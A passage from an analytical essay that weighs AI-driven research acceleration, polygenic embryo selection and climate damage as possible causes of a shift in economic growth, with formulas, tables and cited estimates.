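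Outsiders cannot check that judgement properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small randomised trial that offers cleaner evidence on a narrower question. Researchers tried to make a training program run faster with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The trial had no group working without AI, and the program's running time was easy to measure.

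These findings are compatible. A tool that writes code and runs experiments can double a team's speed while people still choose the questions and catch the mistakes, but explosive growth requires the tool to do those jobs too.

### What has reached the economy?

American companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and their equipment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how the economy would differ without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending above the earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. The buildout had therefore raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. The stock market gains that came with it made shareholders richer and more willing to spend, which brought the total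 increase to 0.6%.

These figures measure the effect of building data centres, not of using them, so Furman's simulation would give the same result even if the machines never produced anything useful. He believes AI has also begun to make workers slightly more productive, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and productivity appear small so far. They attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the opposite view, that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms had started to benefit from earlier investment.

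That reading relies on the "productivity J-curve", which Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, applies to AI. Firms first spend time and money on reorganising, which lowers measured productivity, and the gains come later. Under the J-curve, a powerful technology could leave little trace at first. A disappointing one would too, so we cannot tell from the early figures which kind AI is.

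Investors are betting on large gains. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that American investment in AI will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway boom took. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, treat this spending as evidence that firms expect a productivity boom, because the largest spenders risk bankruptcy if profits do not follow. These expectations deserve some weight, though investors in railways and telecoms were often wrong about profits.

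Science is the part of the economy where AI could do most for long-run growth. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week and spending most of that time on more research. If they now do in 33 hours what used to take 40, a full week produces about 21% more. In Jones's model, with a shrinking population, research output per person has to rise by about 4% a year to keep incomes growing at 1%. A one-time gain of 21% would provide about five years of the required rise in research output.

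The gain in discoveries is probably smaller, because scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and more output to verify. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that AI helps less with laboratory experiments. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's requests to ChatGPT. Faster reading produces more ideas to test, but it doesn't make the cells used in experiments grow any faster.

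### One formula, very different answers

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu published *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which became the standard sceptical estimate. His method applies Hulten's rule to the tasks that make up people's jobs:

productivity gain = tasks exposed × share worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of cost

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel responded the same year in *AI and Growth*, using his formula with inputs from other studies. They estimated 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year, with a median of 0.68. The middle column below shows one set of inputs that reproduces the median.

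| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, middle | Aghion and Bunel, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 68% |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Labour cost saved on each | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** | **12.4%** |

No single input differs by more than a factor of four, but multiplying several guesses together makes the highest answer nearly 18 times the lowest. Some of Acemoglu's inputs were also weak substitutes for the figures he needed. His 23%, for instance, came from a study of computer vision because nobody had a comparable figure for language models.

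Both papers predate AI that can finish a week's work, and 20% now looks like too low an estimate of the share of tasks AI could affect. The share worth automating is less clear. It depends on reliability, since a firm that must check everything an AI produces may save little.

The formula also caps the gain it can predict. If AI could do every task, every task were worth automating, and the labour cost fell to nothing, the total gain would be 57%, or about 4.6% a year for a decade, with no further gain after that. The formula adds up savings on the work that people do now. It leaves out machines that build more machines, and research that speeds up further research, so no choice of inputs can make it predict explosive growth. Economists use it to estimate what AI will save over ten years, so their estimates don't cover what happens once labour can multiply, which is the question behind forecasts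 of an explosion.

### AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology

On this view AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Carollo and colleagues think AI appears to have the three marks of such a technology: it spreads widely, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions. Such technologies have taken decades to raise output because firms had to reorganise to use them.

Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, described how slowly factories changed after electric power arrived. Owners had previously arranged their machines around one large engine that drove everything through belts. Electric motors allowed a better layout, but owners had to redesign their factories to benefit, and the new methods spread only after about 1914–17, decades after the first power stations opened. Hospitals, courts and schools would probably change even more slowly, because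 an AI's mistake in any of them can ruin someone's life and someone has to answer for it.

The evidence from 2026 fits this view well. AI can settle famous mathematical problems while national productivity barely moves, because a lack of proofs was not limiting economic growth. The gap between AI's test scores and its useful work inside AI companies is also what one would expect if context, judgement and trust were the scarce inputs.

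Even an ordinary technology can be important. Brainard (2025), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, expects that AI could raise productivity growth for a decade or more. American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6% a year since, according to ITIF (2025), a technology think tank. If AI restored the earlier rate, output per hour after twenty years would be about 15% higher than at the current rate. That would be a great success for economic policy, but it would not be a new growth mode.

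### AI as labour that improves itself

The opposing argument is that electricity is the wrong comparison, because a sufficiently capable AI could redesign the factory around itself, train the staff and invent a better version of itself, which an electric motor could not. AI would also need less reorganisation than electricity did, because it could take over a person's role and use the same software and instructions. A company could copy it, like an em.

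Growth will become explosive only if machines do essentially every task (including physical ones), owners reinvest much of the output, no essential input stays scarce, and ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. History supports the assumption about reinvestment better than the other three.

The last condition can be tested in AI research before the rest of the economy changes. Take Jones's equation for the growth of knowledge, and let AI systems replace the researchers. If the number of chips is fixed, better software is the only source of additional research effort. With S for the quality of the software and c for a constant, the equation becomes

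growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

As before, λ measures how well extra researchers add to one another's work, and β how much harder ideas become to find. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, each doubling of S takes 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, the model, taken literally, implies that S would reach infinity in about three and a half years. If λ stays at 1 but β is 1.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, and progress slows down. If β is 3, Bloom's estimate for the wider economy, each doubling takes four times as long as the last. An explosion from software alone therefore requires β to be much lower for AI than for the wider economy. More chips would loosen this condition, but chip factories take time to build.

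Tom Davidson, who studies this feedback loop, revised his views after METR's study of Anthropic. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. A doubling of speed also rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. But computing power for experiments could still run short later, and some new methods may work only when developers train larger models. He considers an explosion more likely than before, but far from inevitable.

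His argument is careful, but it depends on METR's estimate, and little of the best evidence for that estimate is public. Even after an explosion in software, growth in most of the economy would still depend on robots, power stations and permission to build them. The case for rapid automation of AI research is now fairly strong, but the case for explosive growth in world output depends on several further steps that nobody has yet observed.

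### What would separate the two views?

The view that AI is an ordinary technology and the view that it is labour that improves itself differ on what happens to growth after AI has spread. If AI is ordinary, growth should rise for a while and then fall back once most firms have adopted it, as happened with steam. If it is labour that improves itself, growth should keep rising after people have largely left the work to machines. Better test scores will not settle the question, since both sides expect them, and neither will a few years of 3% growth, which a good ordinary technology could produce.

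AI laboratories could provide an early version of this test. If a company's computing power grew only slowly while AI took over more of the research, continued acceleration would support the explosive view. A slowdown would suggest that chips or ideas were limiting progress. Outsiders would need to see the data, including the kind that Anthropic redacted.

One public bet is on whether American output per person will rise by 15% in a single year by 2033. Sustained growth at that rate would double output per person every five years, three times as fast as output doubles in Hanson's industrial mode. But a single year is a poor test because, by official estimates, American output per person rose by more than 15% in both 1941 and 1942, as war production put idle workers and factories to use, and no new growth mode followed. Several consecutive years above 5%, without a recession to recover from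 and with the labour share falling, would be better evidence. If there is no such rise by the end of 2033, that would count against the fastest forecasts, but a slower version of the same feedback could still be under way.

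## Could genetic engineering act fast enough to matter?

Genetic engineering would make people more able instead of replacing them, so it can only work as fast as people grow up. A child conceived in 2030 with the help of a genetic test will start work around 2050 and, if she becomes a scientist, will probably do most of her research after 2060. Editing the genes of adults would avoid this delay, but that route is the furthest from use. Embryo selection, the most advanced route, is already on sale.

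### Choosing among embryos

Technicians compare embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) by taking a few cells from each and reading their DNA. Clinics have long used such tests to avoid embryos with extra chromosomes or single-gene diseases. Companies now add polygenic scores. Researchers build these by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results or medical records, then giving each genetic variant a small weight.

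American parents can buy predictions of their embryos' intelligence. Nucleus Genomics launched its embryo service in June 2025. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that the service screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predicts height, body mass index, hair colour and intelligence. Within weeks a rival, Herasight, offered a score worth six to nine extra IQ points, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

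IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which means that about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The expected gain from implanting the embryo with the highest score, instead of a random one, is

gain = i(n) × r × 15/√2

Here r is the correlation between the score and IQ. The formula divides by √2 because the genetic variance among siblings is half that among strangers. The factor i(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so each extra embryo adds less than the one before.

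Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known estimates in 2014. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains that they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos, which gives a gain of 11.5 points from the best of ten. The formula produces the same result if half the variation in IQ is genetic and a score can measure all of it. No existing score comes close. The table compares their figures with what the formula gives for weaker scores. (The row for five embryos is an addition to their table.)

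| Embryos | Shulman and Bostrom | Score that explains 19% of variation | Score that explains 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.0 | 6.9 |

The last column roughly reflects the state of the science in 2019, when Ehud Karavani and colleagues put the likely gain at about 2.5 IQ points. They also studied large families with adult children and found that the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

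Scores have since improved a good deal. In September 2026 Nucleus tested a new model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry and found that it explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability within families. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* notes that the company's headline figure of 14.3 points is the gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is 7.2 points, almost exactly what the formula gives. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a less accurate score, which explains 14%, and treats its result of about 6 points as an upper bound.

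Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. The reasoning test in UK Biobank, the database behind much of this research, has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so it measures ability poorly. A genetic score that correlates at 0.36 with the test results may correlate at about 0.46 with ability itself, which would raise the expected gain from selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos from 5.9 to 7.5 IQ points. The correction is standard, but nobody has checked it on children who were selected as embryos. According to Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the first baby born after this kind of screening arrived in mid-2020.

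Even with an average gain of 7 points, roughly a quarter of the selected children would still score below the average of the siblings they might have had, if siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of about 11. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ, and Nucleus said it would appeal (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). Nucleus could be right about the average gain even if it cannot reliably identify that embryo.

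All these figures assume that every embryo would become a healthy baby. In practice, the best embryo may not survive freezing, and the second best may not implant. Gwern modelled these losses for two groups of real IVF patients, who also started with fewer usable embryos. With the best score available in 2016, the gain fell from about 3 points for an ideal choice among ten embryos to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. A similar proportional loss would reduce Nucleus's 7.2 points to between 0.9 and 1.6. Younger women with more eggs would do better, but they rarely need IVF.

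### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

The number of eggs is the tightest limit, because a typical IVF cycle yields only about five embryos. If laboratories could turn skin or blood cells into stem cells, and those into eggs, a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos. But *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that the gains level off after about 40 embryos, with 10.5 points expected from 100 embryos and only 11.5 from 200.

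Repeated selection would avoid that limit. Technicians would choose the best embryos and grow their stem cells into new eggs and sperm within about six months. They would then combine these into new embryos and choose again. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing one embryo in ten could add up to 65 points over five rounds and up to 130 over ten. Existing tests cannot measure such abilities, and nobody knows whether the effects of genes would keep adding up so far beyond the range of people alive today. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) summarises their paper more cautiously, predicting significant but probably not drastic effects from ordinary selection over 50 years, and "very large changes" only if eggs and sperm grown from stem cells work in humans.

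In 2016 the biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy, fertile pups. In June 2026 the company Conception announced in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it had turned human blood cells into stem cells and then into early eggs, though it has not yet grown them to maturity. *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel* (Vazquez, 2026) describes preliminary work that produced fertilisable human eggs with the technique used to clone Dolly the sheep, which places the nucleus of a skin cell in an emptied donor egg. This could help infertile women, but each new egg uses up an existing one, so the method does not relieve the shortage of eggs.

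Laboratory-made sperm are at a similar stage. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania transplanted human stem cells into mice along with supporting tissue. Some of the cells began the special division that leads to sperm, but none matured fully, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*. Companies have nevertheless begun to promote laboratory-made sperm. Delange (2026) considers this premature in *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*.

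Repeated selection requires both eggs and sperm that work reliably through several generations in the laboratory. It would also need many unrelated donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the people who raised them. Gwern estimates that the first such embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million and thinks the method may be decades away. Spreading that cost over many children would lower the cost per child but weaken the family connection further.

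### Editing embryos and adults

Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly instead of relying on a lucky combination of the parents' genes. It suits diseases that depend on one gene. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

Intelligence is a much harder target because each variant has a small effect. Suppose 10,000 equally common variants contribute equally to IQ and account for half its variation. Changing one copy of one variant would then add about 0.15 points, so a gain of 10 points would take about 67 edits. Gwern judges that current methods cannot safely make more than a few. Scientists would also have to find the variants that affect the brain. A polygenic score can use nearby variants that have no effect themselves, because people usually inherit the two together,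 but editing those would not raise IQ.

Doctors already edit the genes of adults to treat disease. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease in which doctors remove a patient's blood-forming cells, edit them and return them. Editing an adult's genes to raise intelligence would be harder because doctors can't remove and return the brain's neurons. An editing tool would have to reach billions of them in a living person, and many of the relevant genes probably have their effect before birth or in childhood. No company sells gene editing for intelligence, either for embryos or for adults.

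### What the law allows

| Country | Choosing an embryo by an intelligence score | Implanting an edited embryo |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal law against it | Congress bars the drug regulator from considering applications |
| United Kingdom | Clinics may test only for approved serious conditions | Illegal |
| Germany | Clinics may test only for serious hereditary disease or a likely miscarriage or stillbirth | Illegal |
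| China | Clinics may select only for medical reasons | A crime since 2021 |

Patients can sometimes get around these rules. In Britain, for example, they can ask for their embryos' raw genetic data and send it to an American company. British law also bars clinics from treating patients with eggs or sperm grown from stem cells, so Parliament would have to change the law before anyone there could use repeated selection.

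Doctors' organisations are sceptical of polygenic screening even where the law allows it. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine stated in December 2025 that there is too little evidence for clinics to offer it. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) finds scientists divided on the question. Attitudes could soften, as they did towards IVF after healthy babies were born.

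### Thirty years for a fifth of a point

Suppose that from 2030 a tenth of all babies gain 10 IQ points. This assumption is generous, because a 10-point gain with Nucleus's score requires about 40 healthy embryos per couple. Vazquez reports that assisted reproduction already accounts for more than 10% of births in Spain, but few countries come close, and most parents who use it do not select for intelligence.

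Suppose also that people work from age 20 to 65 and that the number of births is the same every year. By 2060, ten of the 45 year-groups at work, or 22%, include selected children. These children make up a tenth of each of those groups, so they are 2.2% of all workers. Average ability among workers has therefore risen by 2.2% of 10 points, or about 0.2 points.

That is a tiny change. Average IQ scores in many rich countries rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, probably because of better schooling and health, and economic growth did not surge. Genetic selection would need 30 years to raise scores by as much as they rose then in less than one year. If each point made a worker 1% more productive, a common rough estimate, output in 2060 would be 0.2% higher. An economy growing by 2% a year gains that much in about six weeks.

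### Exceptional people

The number of exceptional people may matter more than the average. On a normal curve with an average IQ of 100, 0.135% of people score above 145. If a group's average rises to 110 and the spread stays the same, 0.98% of them do, about seven times as many. A small group can therefore add noticeably to the number of exceptional people while barely changing the whole population's average.

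| Year | Selected share of workers | Rise in average IQ | Increase in workers above 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2060 | 2.2% | 0.2 | 14% |
| 2075 | 5.6% | 0.6 | 35% |
| 2095 | 10% | 1.0 | 63% |

The average is the better guide if innovation comes from millions of people making small improvements at work, but the last column is better if a few thousand people produce most of the important ideas. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) suggests that dramatic genetic changes could have a large impact even if they reached only a small fraction of humanity, and that they would most help research that depends more on "genius" than on money or experience.

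Even the increases in the last column are modest compared with the rising difficulty of finding ideas. On Bloom's estimate, research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to keep incomes growing by 1%. If only people with IQs above 145 did useful research, the extra 14% in 2060 would provide a little over four years of that growth in effort, and the extra 63% in 2095 about sixteen and a half. The result also depends heavily on the size of the IQ gain. If the gain is 7.2 points instead of 10, the increase in 2060 falls from 14% to about 7%. If it is 1.6 points, the top of the range after IVF losses, the increase is about 1%.

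There is a quicker source of exceptional researchers. By the same curve, a world of 8 billion people already has about 11 million who would score above 145 if the world average were 100. Many of them never get the chance to do research, as Jones noted of China and India. Training and employing more of them would produce results within a decade, without waiting for anyone to be born. (A high IQ is not enough to make someone a good scientist, which weakens both arguments equally.)

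Repeated selection could matter even if it produced few children, because its gains could be so large. On the same assumption about the world average, about 4,000 of the roughly 130 million children born each year would have an IQ above 160. If clinics produced 10,000 children a year with an average of 160, half of them would exceed that level, more than doubling the yearly number. That could plausibly speed up science a great deal, if the predicted gains are real at that extreme. It would also put a very small group in a strong position to dominate science and business, which matters if a transformation is judged by who holds power.

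### Would the gains compound?

People who were selected as embryos could later select among their own embryos. If both parents gained 10 points from selection, their child inherits the whole advantage on average, and choosing the best embryo again would add to it. But a child with only one selected parent inherits half, so if selected people mostly have children with unselected people, each generation loses much of the previous one's gain. Continued selection also uses up the useful genetic variation within a family. The second generation would not be working until about 2080, because its parents have to grow up first.

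Parents also rarely want to improve only one trait. If they give equal weight to four unrelated traits, each improves by half as much as it would alone, so a gain of 7.2 IQ points becomes 3.6. The combined benefit may still be larger, and Gwern argues that variants linked to higher intelligence tend to go with better health. Many parents would probably prioritise avoiding disease. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) found that implanting the embryo with the lowest risk can substantially reduce the chance of a disease, while only rejecting embryos with very high risk achieves little. Reducing disease would be valuable to the families but would do less for economic growth than raising intelligence.

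Selection would reach some populations later than others. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects that researchers have studied mainly people of Western European ancestry. Scores work less well for everyone else. If a score kept 60% of its effect in another population, the expected gain from ten embryos would drop from 7.2 points to 4.3. Larger studies in Asia and Africa could close this gap, but until then the method would work best for a minority of the world's births. Cost narrows the group further, and *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) observes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford.

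Gwern doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF for embryo selection, because IVF is unpleasant and expensive. Making eggs from a blood sample would remove much of that obstacle, so it would increase demand for selection as well as the gains from it.

On these figures, ordinary embryo selection will not transform the economy this century, even if uptake is high. Repeated selection might, but it would take decades. If laboratories could grow reliable human eggs and sperm by 2040, five rounds of selection would take until about 2043, and the first children would turn 30 around 2073. AI might shorten the laboratory work, but the children would still need to grow up. Genetic engineering could therefore bring about the next great change only if every faster candidate failed or took until late in the century.

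## Could climate change redirect history on this scale?

Climate change is about as slow as genetic engineering, but it is already well under way. The world is roughly 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reported that current policies could bring warming to 2.8°C this century, with further warming after that. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) also gives UNEP's figures of 2.6°C if governments keep their national pledges and 2.1°C if they meet their net-zero targets as well. Warming will certainly pass 1.5°C. To bring it back to that level by 2100, the world would have to cut emissions very fast and remove about eight years' worth of carbon dioxide emissions from the air.

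The outlook has nonetheless improved. According to the newspaper Dawn, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming when governments adopted the Paris Agreement a decade ago. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since. Climate modellers have also revised their scenarios. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) bases its middle scenarios on current policy and uses the hottest ones to explore extreme risks.

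Actual warming could be well above or below 2.8°C, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate, estimated in 2021 that doubling its concentration in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, and very likely between 2°C and 5°C. Scaling 2.8°C in the same proportions gives 1.9°C to 4.7°C. The range for 2100 is narrower, because the oceans take centuries to warm fully, but 4°C remains possible even if emissions don't rise.

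### Does heat lower output once or slow its growth?

Economists disagree about whether an economy recovers the growth it loses in a hot year. An economy of size 100 that normally grows by 2% a year would reach 102 after one year and 104.04 after two. If an unusually hot first year halves its growth, it reaches only 101. If temperatures return to normal in the second year, the economy may catch up to 104.04, for example because builders finish the work that the heat delayed. Or it may grow at its usual 2%, reach 103.02 and stay about 1% behind permanently, perhaps because firms lost money they would have invested.

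Now suppose every year is that hot. An economy that catches up loses 1% each year and regains the previous year's 1%, so it stays 1% below its old path and grows as fast as before. Economists call this a level effect. An economy that never catches up loses another 1% every year, so its growth rate stays at 1%. This is a growth effect, and *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) explains that it makes the gap widen indefinitely. The two effects look identical in the first year and diverge later, but so many other things affect an economy that the difference is hard to detect.

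*Climate determinism reborn* (2025) criticises models in which a country's economic growth rate depends on its temperature. Taken literally, such models imply that hot countries fall behind cool ones without limit, yet Singapore, almost on the equator, became one of the richest countries in the world. The paper argues that these models fit past data only because unexplained factors offset the supposed effect of climate. Other economists relate growth to changes in temperature instead. According to *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (2022), the expected damage to growth in some of their models is proportional to the rate of warming, so it stops accumulating once temperatures settle.

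That makes a lasting effect on growth hard to believe over several centuries. The dispute matters less for the period up to 2100, because temperatures will probably be rising for most of it, and repeated losses in the level of output also slow growth while they continue. Some costs, such as air conditioning, recur every year in a hotter climate, while others, such as moving a business away from a rising sea, come once. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026) draws this distinction and adds that fast warming costs more than slow warming, because owners have to abandon more buildings and equipment early.

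### How large is the damage?

Older studies estimate that each degree of warming lowers GDP by 1% to 3%. They compare a country's hot years with its cooler ones, after subtracting whatever affected every country in the same year. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, argue that this misses much of the harm, because extreme weather follows the temperature of the whole planet more closely than that of a single country. By tracing how output changed after natural swings in world temperature, they estimate that one degree of warming eventually lowers world GDP by more than 20%.

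The argument about extreme weather is plausible, but the method relies on a few decades of data from one planet. If a warm year coincides with an oil crisis or a financial crash, their effects are hard to separate. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* leaves out time-series studies like this one for that reason. The estimate in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* has also changed a lot from the 12% in an earlier version. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published the paper in 2026, according to Owen and Schneider in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*. The result should be taken seriously as a high estimate, but not yet as the best one.

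The other famous high estimate no longer stands in its original form. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz and two colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a study in *Nature* that related growth to changes in temperature and rainfall. It projected that incomes would be 19% lower within 26 years than they would otherwise have been. Critics pointed out that it also implied a 62% loss of world GDP by 2100, about three times as much as similar studies had found. They also showed that the excess disappeared when they removed faulty data for Uzbekistan. Kotz and his colleagues retracted the study in December 2025 (Retraction Watch, 2025).

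Their revised version, posted as a preprint, gives a loss of 17% by mid-century, with a range of 6% to 31% according to Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* defends the field partly by pointing to how close the new figures are to the old ones. But Christof Schötz, one of the critics, says the revision still treats regions with linked economies as separate pieces of evidence. He had calculated that correcting this in the original study made its results statistically insignificant. The world projection was also never very secure, since removing one country shrank it by two thirds.

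The NGFS, a climate network of central banks, had already based its scenarios on the study, projecting losses of 15% of world GDP by 2050 and 30% by 2100 with 3°C of warming. NGFS (2025) announced that its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, would use a new method. Arguments over data continued after the retraction. Pielke (2026), in *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, claims to have found major errors in two other prominent papers, which estimate the cost of past heatwaves.

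Newer work continues to find that warming slows growth. In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner combined climate projections with data on daily temperatures and growth in 1,659 regions. They found that simpler calculations underestimate the harm from warming because some seasons warm faster than others. Correcting for this lowers annual growth at mid-century by a further 0.052 percentage points, about 16% of the simpler estimate. That implies a simpler estimate of about 0.33 points and a total of about 0.38.

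### How much damage would end growth?

Suppose income per person would grow by 2% a year without further warming. By 2100 it would be

1.02^74 ≈ 4.3

times its 2026 level. The table shows what various amounts of damage would leave.

| Damage by 2100 | Income per person (2026 = 1) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 2.0% |
| 20% loss | 3.5 | 1.7% |
| 27% loss | 3.2 | 1.6% |
| Growth half a point slower | 3.0 | 1.5% |
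| 50% loss | 2.2 | 1.0% |
| 62% loss | 1.6 | 0.7% |
| 77% loss | 1.0 | 0% |

The 27% row applies Bilal and Känzig's figure to the 1.4°C of warming still to come under current policies. The 50% row uses the loss in the title of Guenther (2025), *Climate Change Could Cut the Economy in Half*. A loss of that size would still leave people more than twice as rich as today. The same is true of every other estimate above except the retracted 62%, which would still leave them 60% richer.

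To cancel all growth until 2100, warming would have to destroy 77% of the income people would otherwise have had, or take two percentage points off growth every year. At Bilal and Känzig's rate, that loss would require about 6.6°C on top of today's warming. Undoing industrialisation would require world income to fall by 97%, from its level in 2000 to the highest of DeLong's pre-industrial figures.

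These results depend on the 2% growth rate, which comes from outside the damage estimates. In *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions*, Carbon Tracker objects that the central banks' scenarios assume strong growth even at high levels of warming. This matters because if a shortage of researchers cut growth to 1% a year, incomes would only double by 2100, and a 52% loss would wipe out the whole gain. Climate damage is much more likely to end growth if growth is already weak.

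### What the averages hide

World GDP measures the value of output, not the number of people who depend on it. The countries the World Bank classes as low-income have more than 600 million people but produce less than 1% of world output. If their economies disappeared, world GDP would fall by less than it normally grows in a year.

An average can also hide a small chance of ruin. A 95% chance of losing 20% and a 5% chance of losing 80% give an average loss of 23%, which looks manageable, but the 80% loss would end growth. In remarks to the Guardian quoted by Common Dreams, Jesse Abrams, a climate researcher at the University of Exeter, criticised "a big mismatch" between some economic models, which show a 10% loss at 3°C to 4°C of warming, and climate scientists, who expect society to stop functioning as we know it.

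The models' omissions explain part of the mismatch. The damage estimate that the central banks used excluded sea-level rise and tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse. UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), lists ice sheets, frozen soils that store carbon, ocean currents and coral reefs as systems at risk. Melting ice sheets would raise the sea by metres over centuries, which allows time to move cities, at enormous expense, whereas a collapse of the Atlantic current that carries heat northwards could shift rainfall and cool north-western Europe within decades. Statistical studies of past weather cannot measure the damage from such a collapse, because none has happened since economic records began.

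The most direct way such changes could cause a general breakdown is through food shortages. The world's cereal stocks amount to roughly 30% of a year's consumption, so they would run out if several major farming regions failed together and harvests fell 15% short two years running. Governments might make the shortage worse by hoarding, as Russia did when it banned wheat exports after the drought of 2010. Farmers feed about a third of all cereals to animals, so rich countries could survive a bad decade by eating less meat, but the high prices that led them to do so would leave poor countries hungry.

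In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected this sort of chain reaction. They identify hunger, extreme weather, disease and war as the main routes to mass death, and add that a warmer world might recover less well from another disaster. In one scenario they cite, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million now. Some would live in nuclear-armed countries. Many of the two billion would presumably try to leave, and neighbouring countries might resist.

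Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that climate research already pays too much attention to extreme scenarios, many of which assume implausibly high emissions. Their criticism is fair for the two-billion figure, which comes from a scenario that combines high emissions with rapid population growth, both of which now look less likely. Kemp and colleagues answered that moderate emissions could still cause extreme warming if the climate proves unusually sensitive, and that moderate warming could do extreme damage in a fragile world. The first claim is sound physics, and the second is plausible, though Kemp and colleagues give no probability for it.

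*Planetary Solvency* (2025), by Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and scientists at Exeter, went further, warning that the world economy could lose half its output between 2070 and 2090. The figure is a judgement about severe risks rather than the result of an economic model. Actuaries have good reason to start with the risk of ruin, because European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Applying that standard to the climate gives a strong argument for cutting emissions, but it doesn't give the probability of ruin, which we need to compare climate change with the other candidates.

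### Great suffering without a new era

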